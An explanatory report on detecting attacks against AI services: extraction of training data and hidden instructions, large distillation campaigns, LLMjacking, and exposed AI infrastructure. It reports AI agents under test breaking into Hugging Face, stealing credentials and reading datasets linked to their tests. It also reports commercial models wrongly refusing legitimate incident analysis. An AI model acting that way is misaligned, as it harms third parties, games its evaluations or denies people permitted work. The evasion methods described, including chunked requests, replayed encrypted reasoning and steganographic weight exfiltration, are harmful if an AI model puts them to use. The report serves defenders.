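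A membership test wouldn't reliably show which texts are at risk of extraction. Hayes and colleagues estimated how hard it would be to extract the 713 texts that LiRA, a membership test, had correctly picked out. Even for the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

### What an output filter can catch

An output filter for memorised text compares each answer with the training data before the user sees it. The simplest version blocks any answer that shares a run of 50 tokens with the training data.

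Blocking answers that match memorised training text avoids much of the base rate problem, because the provider doesn't need to decide whether the customer is an attacker. The block stops the leak in either case, and an innocent customer loses one answer instead of an account. The provider could also count matches for each account, since one that receives memorised text at 150 times the normal rate would soon stand out.

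A match is not always a leak, because a model may quote a law, a software licence or a famous speech word for word at the customer's request. The provider therefore has to allow some quotations, either by listing permitted texts or by setting a higher length limit, but both methods can miss leaks.

Ahmed and colleagues found that filters worked inconsistently. At first, Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to a page about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted material. They made this less common by changing the settings and wording of their requests. The longest nearly unbroken passage they recovered from the book through Gemini was 9,070 words, far above any reasonable limit for a filter match.

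Ahmed and colleagues found that they could avoid some filters and refusals by limiting how much text they requested at a time. This suggests that some safeguards checked each answer separately. A filter that added up the matches over a whole conversation would be harder to avoid this way. Refusals were unreliable too, since GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later accepted an identical one.

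Exact matching also fails when a model changes a few words. Ahmed and colleagues measured success with a more tolerant method that a filter could borrow. It finds identical passages, joins those separated by no more than two words, and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins passages separated by up to ten words and keeps only those of at least 100 words. The share of the book recovered is:

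share recovered = words in the remaining passages / words in the book

The final limit of 100 words makes false matches very unlikely but misses shorter leaks. A telephone number or password is far shorter than 100 words, or even 38, and revealing it may do more harm than revealing a page of a novel.

Paraphrased training data is even harder to detect. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it produced a scene with the same characters and events in different words. Their method scored this zero because it measures only copying. That may be the right result for a novel, but a patient's diagnosis is equally private in any wording, and a filter that looks for shared phrases will miss a paraphrase of it.

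### Attempts to obtain hidden instructions

An output filter can protect the hidden instructions that developers give a model much more easily than it can protect the training data. The developer knows the exact secret text, which is usually short. Comparing each answer with a page of instructions takes little computing power, and few answers to legitimate questions would repeat a long passage from it.

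Direct requests for the instructions are also fairly easy to recognise. One attack that Naseh and colleagues tested tells the model to copy everything before the user's message, which would usually include the hidden instructions. GPT-4o flagged all of those queries and Lakera Guard flagged 58.4%. Naseh and colleagues studied retrieved documents, so the rates might differ for requests aimed at instructions. The experiments described in the NIST taxonomy used a handful of fixed queries, which a developer could add to a list.

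An attacker can also learn what the instructions contain without seeing their wording. The model might summarise or translate them, which would get past a filter that looks for exact matches. An attacker can also find out which requests an application refuses by trying several. Honest customers make such requests by accident, so neither the prompts nor the answers would look unusual.

### Where each attack can be seen

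The table compares what a provider could expect to find if it examined both prompts and outputs.

| Attack | Visible in prompts? | Visible in outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership test on training data | Rarely | No |
| Membership test on stored documents, with natural questions | Rarely | No |
| Open request for stored documents | Usually | Yes, if the answer quotes them |
| Training-data extraction, word for word | Sometimes | Yes, if the passage is long enough |
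| Training-data extraction, paraphrased | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Direct request for hidden instructions | Usually | Yes, if the answer quotes them |
| Working out hidden instructions from refusals | Rarely | No |

Checking a system's outputs doesn't help detect membership tests, because the answers are exactly what the system should produce. A document system could hide which documents it holds by answering some questions wrongly, but Naseh and colleagues point out that this would defeat the system's purpose.

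Developers can also limit in advance what an attacker can learn, in case detection fails. Differential privacy does this for training data by adding random noise during training, so that including or leaving out any one record has little effect on the model. In its strictest form, it guarantees that one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>, where *ε* is a number the developer chooses. With *ε* = 1, a membership test with a false positive rate of 0.1% could recognise at most 0.27% of the training records, however many queries the attacker sent. More noise gives stronger protection but generally makes the model less accurate.

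A developer can also estimate the risk without running an attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio between a model's loss on new examples and its loss on training examples.

For systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, *DCMI* (2025) proposes rewriting users' questions or reducing the documents to short statements about how people and things are related. Such measures may not be enough against attacks that use natural-sounding questions. Nguyen and colleagues tried several defences, including rewritten questions and added noise, and their attack's AUC stayed at around 90% with one of the four language models.

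## What have AI companies detected in practice?

Liu et al. and Khilar tested their detectors on stored queries. Companies that run live services have other evidence besides the queries, and some have published what they found. The best-documented cases are distillation campaigns against large language models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported such attacks in February 2026, and further disclosures followed in September.

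### The first reports, in February 2026

Many of the attackers wanted reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Traces are more useful for training than answers alone, because a model trained on them can learn the steps as well as the result. Providers often hide the traces or show users only a summary for this reason.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, describes an attempt to expose the reasoning traces of Gemini, Google's model, with more than 100,000 prompts. The attackers instructed Gemini to think strictly in the user's language. Google concluded from the range of questions that they wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and kept the traces hidden. It did not name the attackers, and said that such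 attacks came from companies and researchers all over the world.

On the same day, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using "obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI claimed DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with its account of the 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so that it could use the grades to train another model. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

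Moonshot wanted Claude's skills in coding, data analysis and the use of software tools. It used hundreds of accounts of different types to make the operation harder to recognise, but the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans and saw MiniMax switch to a new Claude model.

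In April, the White House made similar accusations in a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). According to Lawfare, the memo cited tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

### The reports of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory on 8 September. Its number is AA26-251A, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice for American water utilities. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew.

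Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The last column is an average, calculated on the assumption that the May–July counts cover all three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
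| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was much smaller than Alibaba's, but its daily average was more than half of Alibaba's. In February, Anthropic had attributed a total of only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have greatly increased its activity since then, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising its traffic.

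Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that the customers thought they were using a Moonshot or DeepSeek model. This is a relay, the kind of campaign that Khilar considered but didn't simulate. Xiaomi instead saved its customers' conversations with its own model and replayed them through Claude.

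When a question is relayed to Claude, the response contains the answer and a coded reference to Claude's reasoning, but not the full reasoning. The reference lets the conversation continue without exposing the reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into readable reasoning in new conversations.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a similar attack on OpenAI's models. The company gives customers the models' hidden reasoning in encrypted form. The attackers copied the encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked a model to decrypt it, so they didn't have to break the encryption themselves.

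The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began at a low volume on 1 July, and that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users. Its investigators then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't say how many of the attempts succeeded.

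### How long detection took

The fastest reported detection is by Google, which says it recognised an attack in real time. The campaign against OpenAI lasted 27 days from the first known activity, but ended only three days after the spike. It is unclear when OpenAI first noticed it. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI spotted the activity on 1 July. OpenAI itself says only that the earliest activity it observed was in the first week of July, which it could also have found later by searching its records.

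Anthropic gives the periods over which it counted exchanges, but not when it first noticed the campaigns. It found MiniMax's campaign early enough to watch the company prepare a new model, although MiniMax had already collected a lot of data. Alibaba had more time, and according to Anthropic, the transcripts helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Delay matters more at this scale. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, almost as many as Anthropic attributed to Moonshot's entire campaign in February.

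### What gives an account away

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, subscriptions used far more than their price suggests, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Help Net Security's summary of the advisory also lists round-the-clock use. These signs and those Anthropic reported make up most of the account-level evidence that providers have described. Each sign also has plausible innocent causes.

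| Signal | Why it is suspicious | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts share a payment method | One buyer may control them all | A company pays for its staff |
| Accounts start, stop and change subject together | A program may be dividing one job among them | Colleagues run the same scheduled task |
| Many versions of one prompt test a narrow skill | Training a copy takes many examples of each skill | An application puts every question into a template |
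| An account is active day and night | Software is sending the requests, or several people share the account | An application has customers in many time zones |
| A new account reaches its limit at once | The work was ready before the account existed | A customer has moved from another provider |
| A subscription gets far more use than usual | A team or reseller may be sharing it | One person uses it very heavily |

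Several of these signs together are stronger evidence than any one alone. But a business that has just moved its customer service to a new provider could easily show four of them, so investigators also need to look at what the accounts are asking.

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many honest customers might write something similar. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

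Requests for hidden reasoning can be easier to recognise individually. A distiller who only wants answers can ask ordinary questions, but few honest customers ask a model to decrypt reasoning from another conversation. This probably helped OpenAI in July, when the 4,000 users sent an average of only four such requests each over two days, far too few to stand out by volume. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects the most valuable data and forces anyone who wants it to ask for something unusual.

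Attackers can change their wording. Anthropic describes one who asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Security researchers may also send requests that look exactly like an attack. According to Tom's Hardware, a team testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. Logs of those tests would contain much the same evidence as logs of the real campaign.

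### Why accounts have to be linked

The campaigns differed enormously in how hard they worked each account. Dividing the reported traffic by the number of accounts and days gives these rough averages:

| Campaign | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 860 |
| Zhipu's collection of reasoning traces, ten days | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | 6 |
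| Campaign against OpenAI, 24–25 July | 2 |

The averages assume that every account was active for the whole period, so accounts that attackers used for only part of it would have been busier while in use. The OpenAI figure covers only requests with the extraction pattern.

A limit of 100 requests per account per day would have stopped most of Alibaba's traffic at its peak, but probably very little of Moonshot's relay traffic. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of about 39 per account per week, which is close to the 33 in Khilar's simulations. At that rate, a detector that needed 1,500 queries from one account would have taken about nine months to collect them.

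A provider that links the accounts can examine all 300,000 requests together, so attackers try to remove anything the accounts have in common. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections. Anthropic still found and banned the pool, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one.

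Even a correct link may not show who is behind the requests. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same proxy services. In a separate case from the September report, one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers within days.

Some of a proxy network's customers may not be distilling models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so someone there who only wants coding help also has to use a proxy. Anthropic's February report describes a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Proxy services also use stolen API keys, and blocking a stolen key can interrupt the work of the company that owns it.

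Anthropic tries to trace suspicious traffic to a particular organisation before acting, instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. It can then act against all of the organisation's known accounts together. But tracing takes time, and the attacker can keep collecting data during the investigation.

### Why companies share what they find

A campaign can also be split between providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies reach American models directly, through cloud providers, and through services that offer models from many companies. When a provider blocks one route, the Chinese companies' software automatically switches to another.

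Zhipu's attempt to copy cybersecurity skills shows how little of an operation one provider may see. According to Anthropic, Zhipu turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. The other company would have seen a customer solving exercises, and Anthropic would have seen a customer grading solutions. Together, the two activities showed much more clearly that Zhipu was producing training data.

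Companies can share indicators, such as network addresses, payment details or the wording of a prompt, without handing over whole conversations. Anthropic says industry partners who had seen the same actors on their platforms helped confirm some of its February findings. But indicators go out of date. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, so a list of account names may be useless by the time another company receives it. A payment method or a distinctive prompt may last longer.

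Providers also benefit from learning about each other's vulnerabilities. OpenAI found that other companies' models had the same weakness as its own and passed its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body where AI developers exchange safety information. The researchers who tested all three companies' models in July found that their attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged their report.

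### Bans, blocks and changes to the product

OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its signup checks and closed the route that let someone replay another user's encrypted reasoning. It also began to check answers as the model produced them and hold back any that might expose the model's reasoning. Anthropic requires some suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who don't. It had already strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers had often used to gain access.

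Some changes apply to everyone, so they work even if the provider doesn't know who is attacking. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing the conversation before Claude's reasoning, because attackers often made such edits to extract it.

Attackers search for weaknesses in these protections before exploiting them on a larger scale. Anthropic describes a trial run of more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract reasoning. Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority, but the attacker then launched a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. A provider can hope to notice this kind of reconnaissance because thousands of failed attempts leave a clear trail in the logs. If it notices in time, it can fix the weaknesses before the main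 campaign.

Anthropic now also charges persistent abusers for queries that it blocks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. In the cost model of Debenedetti and colleagues, this raises the cost of a flagged query. The charge may do little to deter a company with a large budget, but it makes a trial less attractive if most of its requests fail.

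### Altered answers and how attackers check for them

Google says it already has real-time defences that can degrade the performance of a model trained on Gemini's answers. The subtle changes that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend could have the same effect, but only if distillers don't catch them in their quality checks.

An attacker is more likely to notice a large change by the provider than a small one. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of a set of questions right, and the attacker knows the correct answers. With 100 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 3 percentage points, so a fall to 80% would stand out. A fall to 89% would take about 10,000 questions to stand out as clearly, which is still a small number for someone collecting millions of answers.

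The provider therefore faces a trade-off, because small changes are harder to notice but do less harm to the copy. The provider might do better to change something that correctness tests don't measure, such as how fully the model explains its steps. Claude does this openly by giving every customer summaries of its steps, so the defence still works after an attacker finds out about it.

### What Anthropic claims for its newest defences

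Anthropic says distillers now extract 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens, a claim published on 12 October 2026 and reported in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It attributes the reduction to tighter control over how reasoning data moves between accounts, penalties for persistent abusers, and a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts.

A two-stage classifier typically runs a quick test that uses little compute on every request, then a slower, more accurate test on the requests the first one flags. For example, if the first stage wrongly flags 2% of ordinary requests and the second clears 96% of those, the system blocks only 0.08% of ordinary requests. However, an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, together they catch about 90%.

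Anthropic says its classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. If that is a share of requests, a service with 100 million ordinary requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. As with an output filter, an innocent customer loses one answer per mistake but keeps their account. The rate doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier misses.

The claim of a 90 to 99% reduction is harder to judge, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If distillers found a method the company couldn't detect, measured extraction would fall even if the real amount stayed the same. Some attackers may also have switched to other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its cyber safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and another company's leading model, which Zhipu thought were less well protected.

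Even a real 99% reduction could leave a large campaign with useful data. If exchanges fell by the same proportion, Alibaba's peak traffic would drop to nearly 30,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, it would take about five days to match the total that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

One reason to take the claims seriously is that Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. A company would normally have little reason to reject paying customers on that scale, so the decision suggests that Anthropic believes its evidence about who they are, although that evidence could still be wrong.

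### The dispute over who was responsible

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander". On 9 September, the day after the joint advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

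Anthropic and Google agree that distillation is often legitimate, but they object that the distillers had no permission. Anthropic adds that the distillers used false identities to get access. The ministry's point about the technique doesn't address these complaints, but its objection to their factual basis is harder to dismiss, since outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the operators were connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI's post included no technical evidence for the attribution. The company declined to tell him more "for security reasons". This secrecy is understandable because publishing the evidence would show attackers which traces to remove next time, but it means readers have to take the company's word for the attribution.

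Anthropic has described its evidence in more detail, including network addresses and request metadata that matched individual employees. This is more convincing than the use of a shared proxy network would be. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used its February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

The accusers largely name the same parties, but they may not have identified them independently. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities, so an error in one investigation could spread to the others.

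Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought at the time that it was too soon to say whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI's models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic's report that month mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, an attempt by Zhipu on Fable. The public accounts are hard to reconcile, though the agencies may have had other information.

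Some of the advisory's dates are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, though the list doesn't make this clear.

The agencies' strongest conclusion is that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, not just a supplement. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of exchanges only measures how much a company took, which doesn't establish how much its models improved. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, most of which were used to clean up data the company had already collected. A single programming task can also involve dozens of exchanges, so 151 million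 exchanges may represent far fewer separate examples.

The disclosures may also mislead readers about who distils models. Nearly every culprit the companies and agencies have named is Chinese, yet Google reported frequent attempts from businesses and researchers around the world. Providers can't report campaigns they don't detect, and they may investigate some suspects more thoroughly than others.

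A distiller may not need to query the model. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Each conversation may have been ordinary, and the sale took place outside Anthropic's systems. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, which may be how Anthropic found out. A buyer that used another company's model for this work would have left no such trace in Anthropic's logs.

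## Can probing of the tools and infrastructure around a model be detected?

An intruder who gets into the computers around a model doesn't have to query the model, so monitoring queries won't detect the intrusion. The evidence has to come from the machines, the network and the accounts.

Intruders who probe the infrastructure around a model look for inference servers, experiment trackers, training clusters and credentials. An inference server runs a trained model and answers requests. If its owner leaves it open to the internet, strangers can use the model for free, and anyone who takes over the machine can copy the weights. Experiment trackers are programs that record the settings and results of each training run, and often the location of the data. A competitor could learn from these records how to build a similar model and which approaches failed. A training cluster, a group of machines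 that train a model together, offers computing power as well as data. Credentials such as passwords and API keys may give access to all three systems.

These targets differ greatly in size. An API key is a short line of text, while the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). Copying the weights can take hours, but copying a key takes an instant and adds nothing noticeable to a company's network traffic.

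### What honeypots catch

Many attackers look for exposed servers by scanning, which means having a program try one internet address after another. A company may have trouble picking out a scan among its ordinary visitors, but a honeypot is a decoy server that no one has a normal reason to visit. Nearly every contact with it is therefore uninvited, though not necessarily an attack, so the base rate in the formula for the share of alarms that are right is close to 1.

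GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning across the internet, set up honeypots that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, published in January 2026, reports 91,403 sessions over about four months. Two internet addresses accounted for 88% of them, making 80,469 connections in the eleven days from 28 December 2025, or about one every 12 seconds. They tried at least 73 model endpoints (addresses at which a server offers a particular model), using the names of models from eight companies and the request formats of OpenAI and Google.

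The scanners sent harmless prompts:

| Prompt | Times sent |
|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 |
| How many states the United States has | 27,778 |
| The same question, plus the date and which model is answering | 17,979 |
| Nothing (an empty message) | 8,073 |
| How many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

The counts add up to 88,570, about 10% more than the number of sessions, perhaps because some sessions contained several prompts. GreyNoise thinks the scanners were trying to identify the model without setting off an alarm. It believes they were looking for badly configured servers that forward requests to a commercial model at the owner's expense.

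On a real server, none of these prompts would be suspicious, since many honest users begin with "hi". Requests for dozens of models in quick succession are more revealing, because an ordinary customer uses only one or two. GreyNoise recommends an alert for this pattern. It also suggests watching for the exact prompts, although attackers can easily replace them now that the list is public.

The honeypots couldn't show what the scanners intended, and the evidence fits two explanations. GreyNoise concluded that they were professionals building a list of targets, because the same two addresses had previously tried to exploit more than 200 other vulnerabilities. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter article about the same data, suggests they were opportunistic criminals after money, because the scans were so noisy.

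GreyNoise also recorded a second campaign, which tried to make the honeypots connect to outside servers. It came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same software fingerprint. GreyNoise thinks the attackers were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters. Contact with a honeypot is therefore very likely to be unusual, but it may not be hostile.

The data also can't show whether the scanners found any real servers or what they did next. Someone targeting one company has no reason to contact a random decoy, so honeypots on the open internet mostly record attackers who scan indiscriminately. The scanners using the two busy addresses made little effort to hide, and a more patient scanner could have spread the same work over thousands of addresses and several months.

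Decoys inside a company's network can catch more selective intruders, because nobody should come across them by accident. A company might plant a false password in a configuration file and raise an alarm if anyone tries it. SANS, an American organisation that trains security staff, recommends placing these decoys, known as canaries, throughout a network. It expects them to work well against fast AI agents that try everything, but less well against a careful human.

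### ShadowRay: months of unnoticed access

Ray is open-source software that divides AI work among many machines. Anyone who can reach a Ray cluster over a network can run programs on it without a password. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, Ray's maker disputes that this is a vulnerability, because it designed Ray only for strictly controlled networks. But many companies left their clusters open to the internet, and attackers used them from September 2023.

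The Israeli company Oligo Security made the campaign public in March 2024, about seven months after it began. One reason for the delay, according to VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads*, is that the dispute kept the problem from showing up in the scans companies run to find weaknesses in their own systems.

The number of victims is uncertain. VentureBeat wrote that attackers could exploit the AI work of thousands of companies. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* reports hundreds of exposed companies, while its *ShadowRay 2.0*, which covers a later campaign, says the earlier one compromised thousands of servers. Oligo's two figures are compatible because one company can run many servers, but VentureBeat's seems too high.

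Copying data may leave no sign, unlike stealing computing power, which keeps the processors busy at the owner's expense. Oligo found that many of the exposed machines kept a history of the commands staff had typed, which could include passwords for other systems. An attacker could read such a file in a fraction of a second without disrupting the cluster. Unless the machine recorded who opened which file, its owner could not check afterwards whether this had happened.

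An owner who discovers that an intruder has been using a machine's computing power therefore has to assume that the intruder also read everything accessible from it, and replace every password and key on the machine. An intruder who wants only the data would do better not to use the processors, since the extra load might lead the owner to investigate.

*ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025) reports that Oligo detected a new campaign in early November 2025, 20 months after the first disclosure. The attackers were using clusters to mine cryptocurrency. According to Cyber Security News, the number of exposed Ray servers had grown from thousands to more than 230,000, though this counts servers that attackers could reach, not those they had taken over. It also says that the attackers tried hard to stay hidden, which makes sense because mining earns more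 the longer it lasts.

### The Hugging Face intrusion: who noticed what

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems, and the two companies noticed separately. Their accounts give this timeline:

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9th | Earliest action by the agents that Hugging Face later recovered |
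| 11th | The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems begins |
| 13th | Last recovered action |
| 16th | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17th | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask about its own data |
| 19th | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20th | OpenAI finds evidence that connects its agents to the intrusion |

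Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company, which uses a language model to sort through its security records, detected the intruder from a combination of signals rather than from any single event. Hugging Face's later timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of more than 160 an hour. Many would have looked like routine administration on their own.

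Combining warning signs reduces false alarms because harmless activity produces several signs together much less often than it produces one. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and each of three signs appears on an average machine on 5% of days for harmless reasons. An alarm based on one sign would go off about 50 times a day. If the signs were independent, all three would appear on the same machine on the same day only about once every eight days. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, since a software update might cause all three at once, but combining them could still prevent many false alarms.

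It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion. On Thursday 16 July, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th or later. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on Monday, Hugging Face would have detected it on Saturday. Both accounts could be true if a system flagged something on Saturday and nobody recognised its importance until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which supports this reading.

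SANS describes the same weakness more generally, noting that an alarm system can detect every step of an intrusion and still fail if it ranks each step as minor. It recommends rules that raise an alert's priority when several minor events fit together, so that someone is called even at night.

OpenAI's first alert had a different cause. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the tool detected unusual requests involving identities and permissions in its research systems. Agents had been acting against those systems since 9 July, ten days before the alert. The alert also came six days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had no reason at first to connect it to the activity there.

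Stolen credentials revealed the connection, which neither company could have established alone. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same outside account.

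OpenAI said in a statement on 21 July 2026 that its own security team discovered the anomalous activity, and that Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two teams connected. Both points are consistent with the timeline, but Hugging Face noticed first, even though OpenAI was running the agents and had access to their records.

Most of what the agents took was information. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a finding that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the tests they were trying to pass. They also read some technical records of searches. Hugging Face could be this specific partly because it obtained the agents' own logs, a more complete record than most intruders leave, from a service where they had been running code.

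During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial language models, but their safeguards wrongly blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then switched to a model running on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. It said this work would usually take days.

Detection was much faster than in the ShadowRay case. Hugging Face was monitoring its systems and the agents were extremely active, while many owners of Ray clusters apparently didn't know there was anything to monitor. The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence of how quickly the company would have noticed an intruder who took a single file and left.

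### When the first sign is a bill

A thief with a valid key can use a model without breaking into anything. Security companies call this "LLMjacking". The provider receives correctly signed requests from a paying customer's account, and the customer may not find out until the bill arrives.

Suppose a company normally spends $200 a day on a model, and a thief uses its key to spend another $2,000 a day. Over 30 days, the bill is $66,000 instead of $6,000. If the company had set an alert at $400 a day, twice its normal spending, it would have received a warning in less than five hours.

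A thief who spends $20 a day is much harder to notice, because that adds only 10% to the bill and the company might attribute the increase to a busy month. A spending limit caps the loss, but it doesn't reliably reveal a thief who spends little.

The bill also fails to reveal thieves who want data more than computing power, because copying a few documents with a stolen key may cost nothing or add a few cents. The owner has to look instead at how the key was used. A key deserves attention if it is suddenly used from a new country or to request files that its owner has never opened. But staff travel and change jobs, so these signs also produce false alarms.

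The scanners GreyNoise observed were apparently looking for badly configured servers that add the company's key to each request, so the thief doesn't need to steal it. To the model's provider, the requests appear to come from the usual customer at the usual address. Only the company's server can record that they came from an outsider.

### Why stolen weights are easier to notice

Large files take time to move:

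transfer time = file size / transfer rate

A thief copying a one-terabyte file at 1 gigabit per second needs about 2 hours and 13 minutes. If the machine normally sends out 20 gigabytes a day, the thief sends 50 days' worth of traffic in that time. An alarm set at 40 gigabytes would go off within about five minutes, when the thief had at most 4% of the file.

The thief could instead add just under 20 gigabytes a day to avoid triggering the alarm. The theft would then take more than 50 days, which gives the company more time to notice other signs of it and may leave the thief with an outdated model.

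A company can also block transfers above a limit, which doesn't depend on someone responding to an alarm. *Defending against model weight exfiltration* notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed such upload limits, and that Anthropic has announced limits on outgoing data.

The limit has to cover the whole data centre as well as each machine. If 10,000 compromised servers each sent one ten-thousandth of the file, each would send only 100 megabytes, which would take less than a second at 1 gigabit per second.

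### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An inference server is harder to limit because it has to send text to customers. A large service might send a terabyte of text a day. An intruder who controlled its servers could use steganography, which hides one message inside another, to send out the weights in the answers. An accomplice could then collect them as an ordinary customer.

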